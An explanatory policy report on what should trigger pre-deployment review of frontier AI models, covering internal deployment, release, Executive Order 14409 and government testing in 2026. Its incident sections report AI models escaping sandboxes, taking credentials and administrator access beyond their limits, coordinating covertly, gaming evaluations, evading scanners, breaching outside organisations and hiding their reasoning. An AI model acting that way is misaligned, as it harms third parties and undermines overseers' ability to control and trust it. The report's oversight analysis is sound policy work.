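# Triggers for pre-deployment review of AI models: release, capability and internal use

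## What do release, internal deployment and pre-deployment review mean?

A pre-deployment review is an assessment of an AI model's risks and safeguards that must be complete before the model moves to a defined next step in its use. The reviewer may be the model's developer, a regulator or an outside assessor. The trigger is the fact or event that makes the review due. The familiar trigger is release, when a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company, from a few partners to the general public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined American and European rules for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) and found that the rules mostly concern systems used by people outside the company.

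Frontier companies use their most capable models in-house for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Some models are never released. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making heavy internal use of a model it had no plans to release. Reviewing models only at release would miss this internal use, and how much it would miss depends on what counts as release, deployment and testing.

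### One model from training to partners

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic gave the date of its first internal use and described in some detail what happened next. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), in which the company reports its tests of the model.

Training came first. Anthropic pretrained the model on a very large body of text and other data, then post-trained it to turn it into an assistant with the intended character. Anthropic saved checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, and kept several versions side by side, so "the model" already meant a family of models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and the training process rewards success. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from this stage, when the model had no users yet, and found that it tried to get around network restrictions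 in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, reaching the internet when it was not supposed to.

Testing overlapped with training, and before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model snapshot as soon as its training-time evaluations looked good enough. Mythos Preview showed early signs of strong capability, so Anthropic added a 24-hour period in which only a small testing group had access and the model was not used in agentic tools (software in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, such as Claude Code). A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen sets of checks in parallel. For instance, they replayed a week of real internal coding prompts, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leadership then read a single recommendation and lifted the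 restrictions.

Internal use of Mythos Preview began on 24 February 2026. The stage of limited internal use had lasted about a day, though this stage can be much more gradual. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) quotes Anthropic on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, several snapshots of which went into provisional internal use, with uptake broadening over time. Mythos Preview was soon used throughout the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards among its uses, some with frequent human checks and some without.

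Next, some external pilot users received early versions. In the following stage, trusted-partner release, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, through a programme named Project Glasswing, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. Mythos Preview never reached the last stage, general release, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic (2026) described its successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as two configurations of one new model, so a product name may refer to only one configuration of a model.

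The table shows what changes as a model moves from internal use to release. Its contrast between internal and external deployment follows Kwon and Casper, and the intermediate rows draw on the Mythos Preview case.

| Step | Users | Permissions | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | None beyond the training staff | Actions inside practice environments | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
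| Testing | Evaluation teams, sometimes invited outside testers | Whatever the test needs, often with safeguards off | Invited testers see their own results |
| Limited internal use | A small group of staff | Few or no agentic tools | Nothing |
| Wide internal use | Staff across the company, and other AI systems | Company code, computing power, long unattended runs | What the company chooses to disclose |
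| Trusted-partner release | Named organisations | Use within agreed terms | Partners see the model's behaviour; the developer may publish a system card |
| General release | Customers and the public | Metered and logged access through a fixed interface | User reports, independent research, press coverage, rivals' scrutiny |

Permissions are broadest in the middle of the table, at wide internal use, where outsiders still have almost no visibility.

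### Helpful-only models and affordances

Two features of internal use account for most of that peak. One is the helpful-only model, a version that complies with requests the released version would refuse. Developers need such versions for testing because refusals hide what a model can do. In its tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic ran automated evaluations on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score. The slower studies with human experts used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic considered close enough to the final model because the two performed comparably on the automated tests. Kwon and Casper add that companies also use helpful-only models in ordinary research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful. A review of the public version, with its refusals and filters, would then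 not cover the model that staff use.

Outside testers, like the developer's own staff, sometimes use models with weakened safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that outside organisations test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, whereas its generally released models come with classifiers, which are automatic filters.

The other feature is affordances, which are the tools, data, permissions and connections that let a model act on other systems. Affordances are separate from capability. The same trained model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands on a company server, but its mistakes can delete data only on the server. Kwon and Casper list affordances that a developer might grant in-house but never to a customer, such as reading proprietary code, writing to experimental code and launching training runs.

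Mythos Preview had many affordances. It worked extensively as an autonomous agent with access to computing resources, though it was not allowed to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on limited affordances alone to rule out any of the routes to serious harm it had examined. Several times, early versions also searched the memory of running processes and found credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging and source control. An assessor who looks only at the permissions a company granted may therefore underestimate what a capable model can access in practice.

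### Where testing ends and deployment begins

Internal deployment means making a model available for practical work inside the company that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defined it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization", a definition others have since adapted. They took the idea from the International AI Safety Report, which treats internal deployment as one form of deployment alongside external deployment to private customers or the public. Kwon and Casper keep the core of the definition and distinguish internal deployment from development, when a tool exists but is not yet operational. A deployed system performs tasks and generates value.

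Pistillo uses "internal deployment" as an umbrella term for arrangements that may be temporary or permanent, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was available inside the company for six months before release. Definitions differ on whether outsiders can have access. Meta counts only models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", while a definition from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy allows for a few external experts. If a developer lends a model to an outside testing group for a week, the model is still internal under the institute's definition but not under Meta's. Legal usage varies too. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and judged that most uses of "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

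The boundary between deployment and testing is harder to draw. In deployment, someone keeps the model's output, for example by merging its code or training on its data, whereas the output of a pure test is evidence that nobody needs once it has been scored. This distinction works for a multiple-choice benchmark but fails when a model under test also does useful work, because the same session then produces both a finding about the model and software that the company goes on to use.

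Mythos Preview was in that position for weeks. Anthropic used reports from pilot use as primary evidence in its alignment assessment, the part of the system card that deals with unwanted behaviour. It also judged that the model could not yet replace its research staff, based mainly on extensive day-to-day use and the failures seen there. The most concerning behaviour was not found in the 24-hour window and appeared only later, in monitored internal use. For now, a company has to use such a model for real work to learn how it behaves there, because simulated sessions could not easily reproduce very long tasks, the worst behaviour was rare, and a small group of testers could not supply the variety of settings that the whole company did.

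This makes it difficult to draft an exemption for research and testing. Developers never stop learning about a model, so an exemption that applies whenever they are still learning will cover nearly all internal use. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that the company trains and evaluates without intending to release them, yet staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. How the outputs are used is a better guide to whether a model has been deployed than what the developer calls the activity. By that measure, Model 2 was deployed, and so was Mythos Preview from 24 February at the latest.

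### The three parts of a review rule

Any rule that requires a review has to specify its coverage, its trigger and its requirement. Coverage is the set of models to which the rule applies. The trigger is the event that makes the review due. The requirement is what must happen before work continues, which can range from publishing a document to obtaining someone's approval. Coverage and trigger are separate, though discussions of AI rules often conflate them. A rule can cover highly capable models without making the review due when a model becomes highly capable.

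Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a rule that depends on both capability and release. As Anthropic summarises the rule, if the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. The rule requires publication but not approval. A far more capable model that is kept internal would meet the capability condition without triggering the duty to publish. Other duties may still apply to such a model, and Model 2 became publicly known through one of Anthropic's regular risk reports.

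The 24-hour window had the same three parts, but the details differed. It applied to one model, because of early signs in training. The trigger was the model's entry into agentic internal tools, which was blocked until research leadership had reviewed the required favourable recommendation. The same company had both procedures in the same spring, and they fell due weeks apart.

How many weeks depends on the dates. The first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026, and the system card carries the date 7 April. That is 42 days, which bears out the statement by Maheshwari and colleagues that Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement. The small testing group had access for about a day longer. A review with a release trigger could have fallen on several dates, or on none, depending on the wording:

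| The review is due before | For Mythos Preview that means |
|---|---|
| The model enters agentic internal tools | By 24 February 2026 |
| Any outside customer gets access | Between 24 February and 7 April |
| The announced partner programme begins | 7 April, 42 days into internal use |
| The model becomes generally available | Never |

The word "release" is too ambiguous to determine which row applies. Anthropic wrote in one part of the system card that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, and in another that the model "has not been released". A developer that wanted to avoid review could rely on the second usage and give a model to dozens of companies without triggering a review. Anthropic did publish a full assessment, and noted that its policy had not required it to withhold the model from the public.

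Timing also determines which version a reviewer examines. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and adjusted the training several times in response. A reviewer who started on 7 April would have had six weeks of evidence that nobody had on 24 February, and would have assessed a better-behaved model. By then, the company would already have used the versions behind the worst incidents internally.

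## Why are reviews usually tied to the release decision?

Governments tend to tie reviews to release for understandable reasons. Outsiders can see a release, and it multiplies the number of people who can use the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can take them back. Regulators also already check drugs, aircraft and other products before they go on sale. But a review due when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have come after six weeks of internal use, and only some of this reasoning applies to a model available only to staff.

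### Testing the case for release

The most practical advantage of tying reviews to release is that releases are public. A regulator needs no inside information to know that a company has launched a product, and customers, journalists and rivals would soon notice a skipped review. Internal use is not visible in this way. Outsiders know that staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February only because Anthropic later published the date. A rule that made a review due on that day would rely on the developer to report it, at least until someone outside the company could inspect its records. Any internal trigger is harder to enforce for this reason, but the risk from a model does not depend on whether outsiders can see when its use began.

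Even release is not always easy to observe. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) wrote that roughly 100 organisations had been approved for early access to frontier models, and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

The number of users matters mainly for misuse. A developer can vet its own staff, but it cannot vet millions of customers, some of whom will want help with a cyberattack. For misuse, then, a model becomes much more dangerous when it is released to the public. This does not apply to harm that a model causes by its own actions. One employee can start many agents, each with permissions that no customer would get, so the number of human users is a poor guide to how much a model does or what it can access.

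The strongest reason to review a model before release is that release can't be undone, but this is fully true only of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Once others have copies, the developer cannot correct or withdraw them. A developer can switch off a hosted model because it runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic had to end public access to its Mythos and Fable models when the US Commerce Department applied export controls to them on 12 June 2026, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

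A developer can switch off a staff-only model just as easily, but it may not be able to undo what the model has done. Code that the model wrote may stay in the company's systems. De Mooy also points out that AI agents increasingly shape the data and environments that developers use to train the next generation of models, so some effects may outlast the model. If a thief copies the weights, the result is close to publishing them without review.

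Product law is a weaker precedent for tying AI reviews to release than it looks. For decades, governments have reviewed dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, before release. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, floated the idea of licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A check before sale makes sense for products such as cars, which can hurt people only after they leave the factory, but an AI model in internal use is already running, with access to company systems and sometimes to the internet. Drug review also starts before sale, since an American company has to apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental medicine to volunteers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a review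 before a model's first real use, inside the company or outside it.

Tying reviews to release also keeps the number of reviews manageable. Developers train many versions and abandon most of them, so reviewing every one would take far more work than reviewing the few that reach customers. A version that is nearly ready for release is also stable enough for the findings to remain valid. However, nobody outside the company reviews the versions that staff use during development.

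### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A month earlier, some officials had wanted the government to get first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to a newspaper report relayed in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order was close to that position. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a set of tests and a voluntary framework around them.

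The agencies' first task was a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The definition is also narrow because it covers only cyber capability. It would exclude a model that was exceptionally good at helping to design a pathogen or carrying out AI research but poor at hacking.

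A developer may also ask the government whether a model qualifies. This includes models "under development", so a company can ask well before a launch, and the text does not limit the question to models it intends to release.

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Because the period counts back from that release, the order sets an earlier deadline than a rule tied to general release would. For Mythos Preview, the release to trusted partners was the only one announced. Developers may also work with the government to choose the partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

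Section 3 closes with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute.

A model's capability therefore determines whether the order covers it, and its release determines when the access period starts. These two rules come from different ideas about regulation. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory regime, because it would let the government measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Under the current order, however, crossing that threshold does not start the access period.

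A developer could ask the NSA to designate a model it has no plans to release, and the NSA could agree, but the 30 days are counted back from a release date, which the model would not have. The company could then use a covered frontier model internally for years without reaching the point at which the order provides for government access, though it could still offer access voluntarily. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be such a case, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is above the threshold because the threshold is secret.

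Even when a release is planned, internal use can begin before the review period. Had the order applied to Mythos Preview, a full 30-day period before the partner programme of 7 April would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after internal use started. (The date would be earlier if the outside pilot users counted as trusted partners.) *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that a previous draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. That period would have begun on 7 January, well before internal use and perhaps before there was a finished model to test. The commentary considered the cut to 30 days probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A pre-release period long enough to cover internal use may therefore delay the launch of every covered model, and it still would not cover a model with no launch date.

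### The order's voluntary status in practice

Events soon raised doubts about how voluntary the arrangement was. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to press coverage cited by the Center for American Progress. The centre, which is critical of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from these events and added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to gain approval.

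Both companies had outside customers to lose, which gave the government much of its influence. A developer that keeps a model in-house has no launch for officials to delay. De Mooy suggests a milder incentive, in which companies could tell customers that their models had completed the 30-day review. This incentive is also weak when a model has no customers.

De Mooy notes that in the GPT-5.6 episode, the government had also not defined when the review period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when the period ends. She proposes a maximum period after which release would go ahead by default, unless the government invoked a specific legal power. That would protect developers from open-ended delay, but it would not settle when the period starts for a model in internal use, because the developer decides whether and when to plan a release.

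### The unpublished framework

The White House had the voluntary framework ready by its deadline at the start of August 2026, as an official confirmed in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration chose not to publish the text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who described White House meetings with industry to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Their account goes beyond the order in several places:

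| Question | Text of the order | Press accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Does it cover open models? | No exemption | No |
| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before planned release to other trusted partners | In a 30-day period before release, with models as close to public release as possible |
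| Who can use the model during the review? | Government access is subject to confidentiality and insider-risk protections | "Employees" have limited access, and logs record who uses the model |
| Who decides? | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several agencies take part in the review |

If these accounts are right, the framework leaves out the models whose release is irreversible and encourages companies to delay review until a model is nearly finished. The delay makes the government's findings more relevant to customers, but it also means the review happens longer after internal use begins and covers a model less like the rougher versions that staff use first.

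The limit on employees could be important, depending on whose employees the sources meant. If they meant the developer's staff, the framework would restrict internal use throughout the review, which the order does not require. If they meant government staff, the limit would only protect the developer's secrets. The second reading fits the order better because the order's insider-risk protections concern the government's access, but Axios did not specify which was meant.

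The framework's secrecy drew criticism from groups that otherwise disagree about regulation. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected the closed-door process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage among the unresolved issues.

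Later federal measures have focused more on the period before release. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

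In October, three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, with non-public systems among their main concerns. One practice, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This calls for a review well before release, although the company's own leaders carry it out. Neither the Accord nor the October practices, as these accounts describe them, would give the government access to a model before internal use.

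*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Because that work happens inside the developer, such a requirement would not need to depend on release.

### Testing agreements without a release clock

The government also tests models under agreements that predate the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed in autumn 2026, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with it in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft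 and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, these five are all the major American frontier developers. Meta is not among the five, although the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists it as a participant in the White House framework.

CAISI's agreements with developers let it evaluate models before public release and again after deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing can take place in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. These versions resemble the helpful-only models that some staff use, so testing them may reveal more about the risks of internal use than testing the public product would.

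By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name these models or say whether their developers were already using them for practical work or intended to release them. Some may have been only a few weeks from launch. Still, the evaluations are evidence that government testers can examine a model without waiting for its release if the developer cooperates.

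The agreements don't settle when reviews should happen, because NIST describes no event that obliges a developer to hand over a model. Tom's Hardware noted in May that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments, according to De Mooy. An Associated Press report, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers publish crash-test data. Without public reports, outsiders have little way to learn which unreleased models the government has tested or what it found.

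## What can go wrong with a model that is never released?

In an early statement of the problem, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), the research organisation METR argued that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can endanger the public while a company merely stores it or uses it in-house. An outsider could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its developer's wishes. METR also worried that a company could gain immense power in secret. Stix and colleagues developed that concern later in 2025, describing a company that uses its models to speed up its own AI research while nobody outside notices.

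METR considered testing before release necessary, but wanted developers to test earlier as well, before widespread internal use at the latest. In January 2025, the argument was mostly a prediction. The evidence since then is strong for unauthorised action by models and much weaker for the other three routes.

### Theft and insider misuse

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Not releasing the model does little to prevent this. As METR pointed out, a developer can end customer misuse by withdrawing a model and end the risks of staff use by stopping that use, but the weights are worth stealing for as long as they exist. Secrecy helps somewhat, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of.

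*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, put the defences of frontier companies at roughly level 3 on a scale from the research institute RAND that goes up to 5. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, but not the hackers of a well-resourced state. The essay also lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. In the most serious, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. None of the lapses was a theft of weights, and the contractor's access was more like partner access than purely internal use. The lapses are evidence that security is imperfect, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

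The essay is more persuasive about which models a thief would want. Besides helpful-only models, companies keep versions fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, to find the upper limit of what a model can do. They also keep "model organisms", which are trained to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour. Some of these versions may never go through a capability evaluation because nobody plans to release them. A review tied to release would therefore examine the version that is least useful to a thief.

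There is even less evidence of insider misuse. METR feared that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that a few people might secretly decide how to use a very powerful system. None of the accounts of the 2026 incidents discussed here describes an employee deliberately using a model to do harm. This is only weakly reassuring, because the company holds the logs that would reveal such a case, and its leaders could be the ones misusing the model.

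### Unseen acceleration of AI research

AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so a model that can do some of their work is very valuable in-house. Stix and colleagues expect that using such a model would help the leading company extend its lead, giving it a reason to keep its best models for itself. They describe two ways this could end badly. The company might unknowingly give research on future models to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Or the company might keep control of its models and accumulate, undetected, enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

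Either outcome could begin without an incident that anyone could report. Outsiders mostly learn what unreleased models can do when a company chooses to show them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives two examples from mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate a collection of hundreds of proofs. Companies have good reason to publicise achievements like these, but less reason to announce that a model has doubled the speed of their own research. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that this isn't happening.

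### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account of the breach that all the evidence suggested the models were trying to obtain the solutions to the test.

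That account described one of the two models as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. This model was responsible for most of the intrusion, and a review tied to release would not have covered it.

The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI released. The US administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, the day agents in the cyber evaluation gained access to the internet. But the version being tested lacked the released product's safeguards, so a review of the product would have missed the configuration that caused the harm.

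OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the behaviour to training. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task it could not complete without the internet, and the agent tried to get access. Within a week, agents in separate runs were leaving messages for one another on an internal server. Some had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed part of this activity around the same time.

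OpenAI had two more chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, made fixes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Within days, the agents found a new way out, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

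The harm happened during an evaluation, but training may have contributed to it. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. Its investigation also found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A review just before the evaluation would have come after that training, when the model may already have learned some of the behaviour.

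### The stage of each incident

More incidents came to light over the following months. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reports that these intrusions, and similar ones by Meta's models, happened during evaluations.

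OpenAI reported a different kind of case in July. Its staff were already using a model built for long-running tasks when the model posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model also worked around an automated scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment because of such incidents.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model got past the company's network isolation during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which relies on the company's own account. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task.

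The least documented case is the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. Its wording suggests that an OpenAI model was responsible, but it doesn't give the date or the stage the model was at.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened | Stage |
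|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | Anthropic | Early versions of Mythos Preview caused a few dozen significant incidents while staff were using them | Internal deployment |
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Three models breached three outside organisations | Evaluation |
| 8 to 13 May | OpenAI | Agents tried to reach the internet and began leaving messages for one another | Training |
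| 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI | Agents took control of an internal server | Evaluation |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Evaluation |
| Disclosed in July | OpenAI | A model for long-running tasks posted to public GitHub and worked around a scanner | Internal deployment |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model got past network isolation and reached the internet | Training |
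| Not stated | Meta | Models gained access to outside organisations | Evaluation |
| Disclosed by November | Probably OpenAI | A model hacked an Australian government website, the Medicare portal | Not established |

The stage at which each OpenAI incident occurred comes from the company's own accounts, except in the Australian case. For Anthropic's three breaches, the stage comes from press coverage of the company's disclosure, and for Meta it comes only from eWeek.

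Six of the nine rows describe incidents during training or evaluation, so a review due at internal deployment would have missed most of these incidents. A model intended for staff use would have been reviewed only after the incident. The research model behind the Hugging Face breach might never have been reviewed, since OpenAI describes it as a prototype under test, not a tool that staff had adopted. A few models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were already in wider use when the incidents occurred. A review at internal deployment could have examined them beforehand, but it would have needed to cover later tests with the safeguards off.

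The table is only a rough guide to how common incidents are at each stage, because three of its rows are successive parts of one episode at OpenAI, and companies chose what to disclose and in how much detail. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If there were that many, the proportion at each stage could be quite different. Still, one serious breach during an evaluation shows that a model can harm outsiders before it is deployed internally.

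OpenAI has moved towards earlier review. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two of the incidents it had reported in July.

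Internal deployment is still an important step because it gives a model wider permissions. IT之家 notes that OpenAI's staff can then connect a model to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. During training and evaluation, the developer tries to contain the model, and the main danger is that containment fails. Once staff use the model for real work, it can do damage with access the company has deliberately given it.

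### Models that a developer decides to withhold

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI reportedly planned further training on the same base model, the pretrained network from which developers make a finished assistant.

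Shelving the release kept the model from the public but left most of the other risks in place. Someone could still steal the weights. Further training could lead to more incidents like those OpenAI had in May and September. Any product released from this work will get its own review, but that review may not cover what earlier versions did inside the company.

Executive Order 14409 sets its period of government access by counting back from a model's release date. If a developer cancelled the release because of worrying test results, the government would lose its scheduled access just when the developer had found good reason for outside review, unless the developer offered access anyway.

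More models may never be released. In November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said these models were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

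The sources were anonymous, and employees' fears do not measure risk, but Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Toh (2026) likewise argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

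Some people see a compromise in keeping the strongest models inside the companies and letting outsiders use them only through limited products. Business Today gives enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications as examples. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would make a release trigger even harder to apply. A regulator would have to decide whether selling a mathematics service counts as releasing the model behind it. If only the service counts as released, the reviewer might test just its narrow interface while staff continue to use the full model.

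Outsiders can still review a model that is never released. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate what its agents had done. They published a 91-page analysis that dealt mainly with a model OpenAI had never meant to release. But the review took place after the harm, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the training runs in May where the behaviour began.

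A more ambitious arrangement followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they can begin without a release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and OpenAI will give it selected unreleased models and training checkpoints. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

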